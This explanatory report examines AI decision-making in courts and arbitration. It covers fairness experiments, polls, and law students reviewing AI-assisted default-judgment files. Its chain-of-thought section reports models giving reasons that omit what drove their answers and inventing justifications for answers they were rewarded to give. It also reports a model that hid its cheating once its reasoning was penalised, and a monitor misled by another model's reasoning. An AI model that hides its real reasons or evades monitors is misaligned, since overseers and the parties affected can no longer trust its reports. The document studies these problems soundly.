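The machine makes errors too. By the league's own figures, its median error is about 4 millimetres, and 95 percent of its measurements are within about 10 millimetres. It seems to apply no margin of error, according to Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes*, so a pitch that barely touches the zone is a strike. In the first four days of the season, a dozen challenges fell within the system's stated margin, according to ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026), and the machine may have replaced some correct calls with wrong ones. Baseball is more cautious about other disputed plays, where officials reviewing video let the original call stand unless there is clear and convincing evidence against it.

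### Why the owner's agreement is harder

Parts of the builder's case resemble a line call. A surveyor can measure the wall, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the builder or the owner is more likeable. Whether the owner agreed to pay for the wall is a different kind of question. In a line call, cameras record the ball before anyone knows there will be a dispute, and the players don't supply the footage, but the evidence of the owner's agreement consists of messages that the two parties wrote and chose to submit. Engineers can check a line-calling system against a better camera, but there is no comparable way to check what the owner meant by "Fine". If the owner wanted the slope made safe without thinking about a wall or its price, even a perfect record of the owner's thoughts would leave the arbitrator with a question of law.

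Baseball also made it easier to measure whether a pitch is a strike. The league set the strike zone at 17 inches wide, running from 27 to 53.5 percent of the batter's height, and the system checks the ball only as it crosses the middle of the plate. Under the written rules, the zone is a three-dimensional space, and a pitch can pass through any part of it to be a strike.

The written-order clause in the builder's contract similarly makes the claim depend on whether a written order exists, rather than on whether the owner agreed. If the contract had also required the owner to approve each extra and its price in an app, a simple program could have decided the claim. But builders do urgent work relying on a hurried email, and some owners encourage the work and then refuse to pay because the formal approval is missing. Courts that make exceptions for such conduct must again decide whether the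 owner agreed, which the clause was meant to avoid.

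## When do people accept a machine's decision, and when do they want a human to have the last word?

In experiments, people rate a legal decision as less fair when a machine makes it than when a human does. The difference is modest, and for most groups it disappears when a human can overrule the machine, even if that human looks at the case only briefly. Human final review is therefore an easy way to win acceptance, but a court can't treat that acceptance as evidence that the review is any good.

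### Why losers comply

If the builder wins the claim for the retaining wall, they would much rather have the owner pay willingly than ask officials to seize the money. Courts can force some losers to pay, but they also depend on most of them paying willingly. Psychologists have found that people comply more readily when they think the decision-maker treated them fairly, even if they lose. This kind of fairness, called procedural justice, concerns how someone reaches a decision rather than who wins.

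Two parts of procedural justice, having a voice and being given reasons, are especially relevant to machines, according to *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). People want a voice partly because it may change the result. They also value it when it has little influence, because a court that listens to them acknowledges them as members of the community. This works only if they feel heard and don't think the hearing is a sham. Losers want reasons more than winners do, and people accept reasons more readily when these are specific and seem sincere.

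People's reactions to a machine judge were hard to predict. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that computers might strike ordinary people as more impartial than judges, who can't escape their own prejudices or their privileged place in society. But someone who thinks a computer understands nothing might see no point in talking to one. Still, people often treat computers as they treat each other. In one experiment, they rated a computer more favorably when the request for a rating came from that same computer.

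### John Smith loses three cases

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old. In the first, John pays $2,500 for a camera, finds what he believes is a smudge on the lens and takes the seller to arbitration. In the second, the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car and he asks for bail. In the third, he waves a gun during a bank robbery, the teller dies of a heart attack, and he pleads guilty to manslaughter. John loses in every story. He is refused a refund in the first, denied bail in the second and given the maximum sentence in the third.

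The researchers randomly varied three details of the stories. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or didn't, and a hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision was either "interpretable", following a flowchart that anyone could retrace, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7.

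On average, they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human, a difference known as the human–AI fairness gap. The paper's standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly two points, so the gap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The averages for each story, calculated from the paper's regression results, were as follows.

| What John lost | Human decided | Algorithm decided | Gap |
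|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Lighter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The story affected perceived fairness more than the decision-maker did. Participants thought it less fair for a human arbitrator to refuse the refund than for an algorithm to impose the maximum prison sentence. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than a public court. Another possible explanation is that John had sent photographs to support his claim about the camera, whereas nobody doubted that he had robbed the bank. If the first explanation is right, a company that replaces its human arbitrators with software is automating a procedure that people already consider less fair than a public court.

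A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.297 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.305. The researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people in March 2021 to test whether a hearing adds less when a machine decides. This time, participants rated the human judge 0.578 points fairer than the algorithm, while a hearing added 0.287 points and interpretability added 0.295. Neither improvement helped the human detectably more than the algorithm. Together, the two improvements added about as much as the gap, so participants rated an algorithm that held a hearing and followed a flowchart about as fair as a judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

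The comparison favors the machine, because a judge can hold a hearing too, and then the gap returns. Offsetting the gap is more relevant where human procedures are minimal, as in documents-only arbitration. The AI Arbitrator doesn't interview the parties, but software could interview the builder and the owner for an hour each at little cost, and the experiments suggest that both would think better of the procedure.

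Besides fairness, participants had rated how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he'd had a good chance to voice his arguments. Using these ratings in a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed 29.3 percent of the gap to beliefs about accuracy and 27.3 percent to beliefs about thoroughness, compared with 12.0 percent for understanding and 2.0 percent for voice. On this reading, much of the objection to robot judges comes from doubts about the quality of their work, which better machines could reduce.

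That conclusion depends on the untestable assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both the fairness rating and the other answers. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might rate it lower on every question, including accuracy. Participants also read in the bail story that the algorithm was very accurate, in almost the same words used for the judge, but they still believed it was less accurate. A company that publishes a low error rate shouldn't assume that people will believe the figure.

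In these experiments, run before ChatGPT existed, Americans judged a stranger's case. The experiments didn't test whether participants would have obeyed the decision themselves. The evidence that people obey less when they consider a decision less fair comes from research on human authorities. A difference of half a point on a seven-point fairness scale might also matter little in practice. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, so the true effect of a hearing may be larger than measured.

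### A brief review is enough

Hardly any court plans to let a machine decide alone, so the more practical comparison is between a human judge and a human who reviews a machine's recommendation. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. They randomly assigned each participant to a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. They also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief, as Hermstrüwer (2026) explained in a talk on the same work, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

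The hybrid procedure eliminated the fairness gap, and a brief review worked as well as a thorough one. In a smaller experiment published in 2026, 264 participants likewise viewed joint human–AI decisions much as they viewed human ones.

Adding a human closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This finding needs more caution than the main one, because the researchers described it differently as the work progressed. In the Dutch law journal NJB, an earlier seminar announcement under the same title reported that the gap persisted among Black participants but was smaller than among White ones. Hermstrüwer's talk in March 2026 reported that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did. These statements can all be true, but results for subgroups depend heavily on how researchers divide the sample,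 and nobody has yet independently replicated this finding.

The main result gives courts an incentive to keep human review brief. Suppose software drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 80 of them wrong. A reviewer who spends two hours on each draft might catch 50 of the errors, but would take 2,000 hours. One who spends two minutes on each might catch three, taking about 33 hours. If the public rates both procedures as equally fair, a court with a backlog will be tempted to choose the quicker one, which would leave 47 more decisions wrong. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated procedure look legitimate. Fairness ratings don't measure how many errors human reviewers catch.

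Participants in the brief-review group had read that the review was brief, so telling people how little the reviewer does may not be a remedy. The participants may have assumed that an experienced judge can quickly spot a bad recommendation, or they may have cared mainly that somebody was responsible. It's unclear from the published summary which explanation is right.

Some evidence suggests that people do notice how much a human contributes. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked people about predictive policing, school admissions and the matching of refugees to places. Participants rated procedures as fairest when they combined a machine's prediction with a high degree of human involvement. Procedures with little human involvement were again rated as fair as purely human decisions, and fully automated decisions came last. The two studies differ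 in setting and method, and it is unclear which difference explains why their results differ.

Acceptance based on a nominal review may also not last. An owner who has just lost 20,000 dollars has a strong reason to find out how long the arbitrator spent on the file, unlike a person who reads about John Smith and has nothing at stake. The losing party in *LaPaglia v. Valve* went to court because of a suspicion that the arbitrator had let ChatGPT decide. Research on voice suggests that people resent a hearing more when they come to see it as a sham. They might react to a sham review in the same way, but the experiments on hybrid courts didn't test this.

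### Why the polls seem to disagree

Depending on the poll, Americans overwhelmingly support AI in courts, are fairly evenly split on having an AI judge, or reject one by a huge margin. The results differ mostly because the polls asked different questions.

Survey respondents are most favourable towards AI that helps with paperwork. The National Center for State Courts, which supports and studies American state courts, found overwhelming support in its 2024 survey, *State of the State Courts*, for AI tools that translate documents and simplify legal language. These tools are on the lowest steps of the ladder of automation, and people who support them may not want AI to decide cases.

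People are least willing to let AI have final authority. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about using AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision in any of these areas. About 26 percent would let it assist with parole decisions, and 34 percent with hiring. Between 45 and 54 percent, depending on the decision, said AI shouldn't be used at all.

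The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* gives a very different impression. Of 2,002 Americans surveyed from 31 March to 4 April 2023, 43 percent said they would "prefer an AI judge rather than a human one" in a potential court hearing. But respondents were comparing the machine with courts that many of them distrust. In the same survey, 79 percent agreed that courts try to be impartial but don't provide "equal justice to all". Respondents also had no option to choose both an AI judge and a human one.

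If Harris had offered a human and an AI together, many of the 43 percent might well have chosen that instead. Medicine isn't law, but when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March who should read their medical scans, supposing that AI had proved more accurate than humans, 81 percent wanted both, 14 percent wanted a human alone, and 3 percent wanted AI alone. The pollsters took this as a sign of distrust in AI. It may also reflect the reasonable idea that two readers catch more than one, although a less accurate human can make things worse by overruling a correct machine.

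The Rutgers results are harder to reconcile with the experiments on hybrid courts. About half of Americans oppose any use of AI in parole and similar decisions, yet participants in the experiments rated hybrid courts as fair as human ones. The results probably differ because survey respondents were saying whether a practice should exist, which invites objections of principle, while participants in the experiments read about a procedure already in use and judged whether it had treated John properly. A court that introduces AI might therefore face loud opposition beforehand but little complaint afterwards. Average ratings can also hide a minority who object strongly.

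### What makes people ask for a human

There is only weak direct evidence that high stakes make people want a human, although they are the most intuitive reason to want one. In the first John Smith experiment, the gap was 0.20 points larger for the prison sentence than for the camera, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from 0.65 points larger for the sentence to 0.25 points smaller. All the cases were also fairly serious. People routinely accept automatic refunds for 30-dollar parcels, so they may only want a human above some modest sum, but this is conjecture.

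There is better experimental evidence that the type of case matters. Two experiments with 1,822 participants found that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones overall, and trusted algorithms especially little when a case was emotionally complicated. Technical complexity didn't have the same effect. These results are consistent with *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, which found people more sceptical where AI seems to replace human judgement than where it adds to human abilities. They fit less well with the John Smith experiment, where the gap was about the same for a smudged lens and a manslaughter sentence. But those stories differed in several ways at once, and trusting a judge isn't quite the same as thinking a procedure fair. In the builder's case, the results suggest that people might accept a machine's measurement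 of the wall more easily than its view of whether the owner behaved badly.

Distrust of human courts could push people toward machines, as the Harris Poll suggests, but it could also make them suspicious of any machine a court buys. Biały and colleagues report that people's trust in an institution can carry over to its AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct test. In June 2025, 488 people in Germany read about a court using an AI tool, without a human judge, to settle a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, they averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is slightly favourable. How fair they thought the German legal system was made no detectable difference to their answers. Acceptance was higher among people who thought AI was fair, by 0.31 points for each extra point on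 the five-point fairness scale.

Because this was a survey, it can't show that believing AI is fair makes people accept its decisions. The two effects of distrust might also cancel out in the average. Researchers could test the effect of distrust by giving a random half of participants a report on how much judges' decisions vary, then asking all participants which procedure they prefer.

The effect of experiencing discrimination is also uncertain. According to the Harris Poll, a majority of people whom the justice system had mistreated, particularly Black and Hispanic people, would take their chances with an AI judge. In the German survey, people who reported more discrimination were neither more nor less accepting, but the questions concerned everyday slights such as poor service in shops, which need not affect someone's view of judges. The result for Black liberals in the hybrid experiments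 might be because a judge's approval does little to reassure people who think judges are biased, but the experiments didn't measure participants' own experience of courts in a way that would confirm this.

People recognise that machines could save money and time, but that doesn't necessarily mean they will accept a machine's decision. In the Harris Poll, 62 percent thought AI could prevent long waits for hearings, and the German respondents named time as the main benefit, followed by cost. In the experiments on emotionally complicated cases, participants agreed that algorithms were cheaper and faster but were still more inclined to go to court when a human would decide. A better test would offer people with real disputes a choice between a machine's decision next week and a human's in a year, at realistic prices. The American Arbitration Association could collect similar evidence, because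 either party can decline the AI Arbitrator. Data on how many parties decline, and for what sums, would be more useful than another opinion poll.

Familiarity with AI has had little effect on whether people accept its decisions. The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in late 2024 to 72 percent in summer 2026, according to Rutgers, but people remain reluctant to let AI make final decisions. Among daily users, 48 percent say they are worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. In Germany, neither use of AI nor self-rated knowledge of it reliably predicted acceptance. One reason may be that using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works. In the Rutgers survey, 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics, but on average they correctly judged only 49 percent of a set of statements about AI, one percentage point more than the public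 as a whole.

If perceived accuracy matters as much as the 2022 analysis suggests, a publicised error by a machine should increase demand for human review. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody in these experiments saw the machine make a mistake. It might be larger than the effect of a judge's mistake, because a program can repeat an error in every similar case, which gives everyone whose case it handled a reason to ask for a review.

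Losing is probably the strongest motive for demanding a human in a particular case, but the experiments can't isolate its effect. John Smith lost every time in the 2022 study, so there is no winning case for comparison. Resentment at losing can't explain the whole gap in perceived fairness, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated full automation as least fair without knowing how any case had turned out. Even so, the builder and the owner might both agree to a quick machine decision while each expects to win, and the loser would then no longer like the idea.

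## What explanation do the parties need, and can a machine give a true one?

A language model can write reasons that would look respectable in a higher court, but those reasons may leave out what actually decided the case. How much that matters depends on what the parties need the reasons for.

### What reasons are for

Suppose the builder loses the claim for the retaining wall. The builder wants to see that the argument about the owner's email got proper attention, even though it failed. If there is a right of appeal, the builder's lawyer needs the reasons to find a mistake in them. Other builders can learn from a published decision to get clearer orders from owners. Writing reasons can also change the result, because a judge who tries to justify it sometimes finds that the argument doesn't work.

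A machine's reasons are most useful for appeals. The higher court compares them with the law and the record, and a misread clause is an error whoever wrote the reasons. To guide other people, the stated reasons must also be the ones that decided the case. If a builder is told he lost because the owner's email didn't mention a wall, another builder should be able to win by getting an email that does. But if the software was reacting to the first builder's clumsy prose, the next builder may get that email and still lose.

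Software can also answer every argument the builder made, but that doesn't show the builder got a hearing if the program picked the winner first and wrote its replies afterwards. Language models often solve hard problems better when they write out steps before answering, so writing reasons can improve a machine's decision too, but only if the model writes them before it reaches a result.

### Reasons and perceived fairness

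Reasons make a decision seem fairer even when nobody has checked that they are true. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three decisions by public authorities, about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a graduate applying for a master's course. Each participant saw letters with either a human signature or a statement that the process was fully automated, and with one of five kinds of reasons. They rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average rating, compared with a letter that gave none.

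| Reasons in the letter | Example from the daycare case | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty formula | The allocation follows the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity at the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and what would have changed the result | Choosing centres further away could have led to an offer | +0.74 | +1.10 |
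| Rule and cause | The chosen centres have no free place | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case helped automated decisions more than human ones. With these reasons, the fairness gap between human and AI decisions was about 0.2 points, compared with more than 0.47 for each of the other letters. German administrative law lets authorities issue some automated decisions without giving reasons, even though these results suggest that reasons would increase acceptance most for automated decisions.

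The empty formula's effect is a warning, since it made both kinds of decision seem fairer without giving any information. The researchers wrote all the reasons themselves, so the experiment couldn't show whether people notice a false one. It also used simple cases, each settled by one clear fact. Henning and Langenbach leave open how reasons would work in contested decisions that require judgement, such as whether "Fine, do what you have to" was an order.

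Whether an explanation addresses the case may matter more than its style. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies that tested several ways of explaining automated decisions about matters such as loans, promotions and insurance prices. Style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles, whereas a litigant normally sees only one.

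None of these participants had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. A survey that offered that choice would also have to tell people what they could do with the explanation. Suppose one program gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong and gives no reasons, while another gets 80 wrong but explains each decision. If losing parties use the explanations to get 40 of the 80 errors corrected, the less accurate program leaves 40 wrong results instead of 50. In arbitration, where courts seldom correct errors, the more accurate program would probably be the better choice.

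### A sound justification that did not produce the answer

A faithful explanation states what actually produced the decision. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes instructions that such an explanation should not misrepresent the real reasoning or omit anything causally important to the answer. An award can fail either requirement and still be legally sound. In the experiment with repeated questions, the same model wrote well-reasoned analyses for opposite results, which showed how easily this could happen.

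Researchers mostly test a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The prompt (*P*) should affect the answer (*A*) through this reasoning (*C*), a path written as *P* → *C* → *A* in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026). If the prompt also affects the answer directly (*P* → *A*), the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. One way to check is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

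The best-known early evidence comes from a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, summarised in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option always appeared in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often kept choosing that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position. A program that favours whichever party comes first in the file could likewise justify its decision with several pages about contract law and never mention the order.

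Later models sometimes admit such influences. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in another experiment the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often invented justifications for those answers.

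How often a model acknowledges a hint depends a good deal on the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. So a court can't infer much about a model's candour in one kind of case from a good score in another.

Asking the model afterwards how it reached its answer isn't a reliable way to find out. Barez and colleagues describe a study that examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when asked, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

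### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests treat every unmentioned hint as evidence of false reasoning. An explanation in ordinary language always leaves things out because it has to compress an enormous computation. They took explanations that had failed the hint test and checked whether the written reasoning affected the answer. For some models, more than half of these explanations passed other measures of faithfulness.

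They also had models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was hidden in the formatting of the question, more attempts hardly raised that chance. Zaman and Srivastava mostly used small models and don't claim that all explanations are faithful, but they are right that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false.

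This defence doesn't help the builder much, though. If the owner's professional-looking submission changed the result and the award doesn't mention it, the builder can't object to its influence, whether we call the award unfaithful or incomplete. A party who receives only one explanation is also not helped by the fact that one in 16 mentions the decisive factor.

A result from Google shows how training a model to write better reasons can go wrong. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning. Vincent Cheng's Shortform (2026) quotes the figures. Terms associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent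 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without pressure on the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheats at about the same rate.

This training used tasks where the model could cheat to raise its score, not legal disputes. But if lawyers reward a model for reasons that sound like a judge's, the model could learn to leave sympathy for the builder out of its reasons while still acting on it. Nobody has published a test of this for products that draft decisions.

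Convincing reasoning can mislead a checker as well. Exame reports that Britain's AI safety institute used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for rule-breaking by another in a simulation. Astra missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51 percent when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or explained the difference. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems.

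### Naming the right rule

A machine may cite the right rule without basing its decision on it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested this in *Cited but Not Consulted* with seven openly available models. They kept the facts of a case the same but changed the legal question, for instance from whether a state had violated the right to private life to whether it had violated the ban on torture. The models were told to name the governing authority, and across the tests they named the right one in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers. For this pair of rights, however, six of the seven models changed their verdict in only 31 to 59 percent of cases.

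The second figure sounds worse than it is. Half of the 30 cases involved no violation of private life, and in many of those "no" may have been the right answer to both questions, so even a perfect model might have changed its verdict in only about half of the cases. Sadhu and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to test cases where the two correct answers differ.

The study's lowest figures, 0 to 21.7 percent, come from a task that replaced the name of a cited American case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding passage unchanged. A lawyer who relied on the passage and ignored the name would also have given the same answer. The models were fairly small too, so the study doesn't establish how often a leading model cites a rule it hasn't applied. It does show that naming the right authority is easy, because the models usually did so in their opening sentence by repeating the one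 in the question.

### Judges leave things out too

Judges' opinions may be no more faithful than a machine's explanations to what caused the decision. In the war-crimes experiment, judges responded to the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant. A judge who refuses asylum partly because the last three claims succeeded is unlikely to write that down, and may not know it. If an explanation must give a complete account of what caused the decision, human judges would often fail to provide one too.

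Many lawyers would reply that an opinion only has to show that the law and the evidence support the result, not how the judge reached it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a 2026 study of GPT-5.4 on European human rights cases, takes a related position. It ranks appropriate legal reasoning above predicting what the court decided, on the ground that such reasoning makes courts legitimate. The lawyers' reply works well for an appeal about a point of law, but poorly where the law supports either result and something improper determined the choice, because a sound opinion can then conceal the reason the party lost.

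A machine can decide the same case again with one fact changed. Suppose the software rejects a builder's claim in 18 runs out of 20. If it still rejects the claim in 18 runs after someone replaces the builder's name with that of a large firm, the name probably didn't matter much. If it rejects the claim in only five, the builder has evidence that the name mattered, even though the software's stated reasons left it out. Nobody can test a judge this way, and courts don't normally let losing parties question judges about their private deliberations. Researchers can detect bias across a group of judges by giving them different versions of a case, but that won't tell the builder what influenced the judge who heard the claim.

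Rerunning works only if the altered file still makes sense, the software is the same version, and there are enough runs to separate the effect of the change from chance. It also tests only the machine, so if an arbitrator read the draft, disagreed with half of it and signed a new award, a rerun shows little about the final decision.

### The right to challenge the evidence

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that the ability to test a decision matters more than an explanation of it. A person refused a loan for "insufficient credit history" may understand the reason but have no way to check the data, compare the decision with similar ones or see whether a correction would change it. The organisation chooses what goes into an explanation, but people contesting a decision need to choose for themselves what to investigate.

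Stewart collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions on jobs, housing, credit, public benefits and similar matters. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with no access succeeded in one of 11. For those with access, the success rate was between 92 and 94 percent whether the organisation had explained the decision in detail, in part or not at all. In four cases, people had a detailed explanation but no access to the evidence, and all four failed.

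These numbers don't show that access to evidence helps claimants win. Lawyers turn down claims they can't prove, claimants with strong claims are more likely to obtain evidence, and 11 cases are very few. Stewart, who coded all the cases alone, accepts that selection almost certainly explains much of the difference, and argues from fairness instead that a claim should fail because the evidence doesn't support it, not because the claimant never got to see any.

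As a remedy, Stewart proposes a right to put altered information into the system and see the output, without seeing how the system works inside. In the worked example, hiring software rejects Maria, who is 58, with a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. The employer must then justify the difference. The result gives her grounds for appeal but doesn't automatically get her the job.

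This would be far more useful to the builder than the model's internal workings, which are mostly numbers. But Stewart designed the right for people facing a company or an agency, so it would need some changes for a dispute between two parties. The owner should have the same right and should see the builder's tests. Stewart's suggested limit of 50 queries is also low for a language model whose answers vary, since at 20 runs per version it would cover only the original file and one alteration. Somebody independent would also have to check that the test system behaves like the real one, because a company could make the test system behave better, much as carmakers have cheated on emissions tests.

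### A better explanation for the builder

An award might dismiss the builder's claim like this:

> Having carefully considered all the evidence and submissions, the tribunal finds that the builder has not established a valid order for the additional work. The claim is dismissed.

The builder can't tell from this whether the email was the wrong kind of document, too vague or too late. In their Polish experiments, Karp and colleagues asked for more from a draft: the precise legal basis, the facts that met or failed each condition, both sides' positions and a conclusion. They also restricted the model to provisions and facts already extracted from the file, to reduce the risk of invented ones. With a reference for each fact, which also gives a reviewer somewhere to look, the award could read:

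> Under clause 12, the owner pays for extra work only after ordering it in writing, which includes email. In email 112 the builder warned that the slope was slipping, and in email 113 the owner replied, "Fine, do what you have to." The builder argues that this reply covered any work needed to hold the slope. The tribunal disagrees, because neither email mentions a wall and temporary supports would have dealt with the danger. The builder also argues that the owner watched the wall go up in silence. That could have removed the owner's protection under clause 12, but no document shows that the owner was at the house during the work. The claim would have succeeded if the builder had described the wall in email 112, or had proved that the owner saw the work and did not object. The lack of an agreed price made no difference.

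The builder can now challenge the award's reasons. Email 97 may contain a sketch of the wall that told both sides what "what you have to" meant, or an engineer's report in the file may show that temporary supports would have failed. The builder can also test the last two sentences, which are predictions about the software. Adding a description of the wall to email 112 should change the result, and adding an agreed price should not. If the builder still loses with the wall described, the reason given in the award is false or incomplete.

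An explanation like this is most useful while the builder can still respond to it. Parties can respond to a tentative ruling in Los Angeles, but not to an award from the AI Arbitrator.

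## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch many of a machine's mistakes, but they miss others and sometimes change correct decisions. In the closest test so far, law students reviewing debt files corrected most of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations, but accepted some errors that students working without the assistant avoided. When bail judges in one American city overruled a risk score, most of them did worse than the score. The builder and the owner depend on the arbitrator to catch mistakes, because only the arbitrator sees the AI Arbitrator's draft before it becomes an award.

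### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error it can cause. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. An arbitrator would make this error by signing a draft that states the owner approved the wall by email, when the email in the file doesn't mention a wall. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the arbitrator may never consider the builder's argument about the owner's silence if the draft leaves it out.

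A reviewer can accept nearly every draft without being biased. If 98 drafts in 100 are right, a perfect reviewer signs those 98 unchanged. A reviewer who has stopped reading signs them too, along with the two wrong ones, so only the wrong drafts show the difference between the two reviewers. Trust in the machine is justified when the reviewer has good evidence of how often it is right in this kind of case, and checks more carefully where it is weak or where a mistake would be serious.

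In the research that Green reviews, automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Explanations sometimes made people trust a wrong recommendation more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

### Four minutes per file

The closest test comes from the Los Angeles County Superior Court, which is also trying out Learned Hand. It concerns default judgments, which a court can grant to a creditor when the person sued doesn't respond. Defendants there respond in only 6 percent of debt-collection cases, so the staff have to look for flaws that an opponent would normally point out. They review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. A file averages about 55 pages, and a research attorney has about four minutes to check it against more than a dozen requirements.

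Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first measured how well human review works without AI. They had three research assistants check each of 188 files in which a company that buys old debts had won a default judgment. The assistants found, by majority vote, that the court should have refused judgment in 4 percent of the cases, reduced the sum in 10 percent and required an amended claim in 32 percent. The cases it should have refused included debts too old to sue on and claims without essential evidence. There were only about eight such cases, so the true share could be from about 2 to 8 percent. Even 2 percent could mean hundreds of wrongly granted judgments a year.

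The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the software finds the relevant pages, copies out quotations and tables, and discards any it can't match to the original file. After this check, it recommends whether to find the requirement met and links to the passages it relied on. The software is unlikely to invent a passage, though it can still misread one.

Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 files after 80 minutes of training, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers chose at random which students had the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, at about 94 percent compared with 88. They also spent 25.9 percent less time on each requirement, or roughly a minute and a half less per file. The table shows the five requirements on which some files were defective.

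| What the students checked | Accuracy: student alone | Accuracy: machine alone | Accuracy: student with machine | Defects caught, without and with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% | 91%, 97% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 79%, 86% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 68%, 63% |
| Who has owned the debt since | 88% | 92% | 93% | 50%, 50% |
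| Sum requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 61%, 94% |

The biggest gains came where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. For such facts, checking an answer is much quicker than finding it.

### What happened when the assistant was wrong

Worledge and colleagues looked for automation bias by counting how many of the assistant's wrong recommendations were corrected by the students using it. These students corrected most of them, but students without the assistant tended to do slightly better on the same files. The difference apparently comes from cases where a wrong recommendation led students away from an answer they would have reached alone. It was small for each requirement but appeared across requirements, even though every recommendation came with citations.

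Accuracy still rose overall, because the recommendations corrected more answers than they made wrong. The accuracy figures imply only about a hundred wrong recommendations in the experiment, too few to measure the bias precisely.

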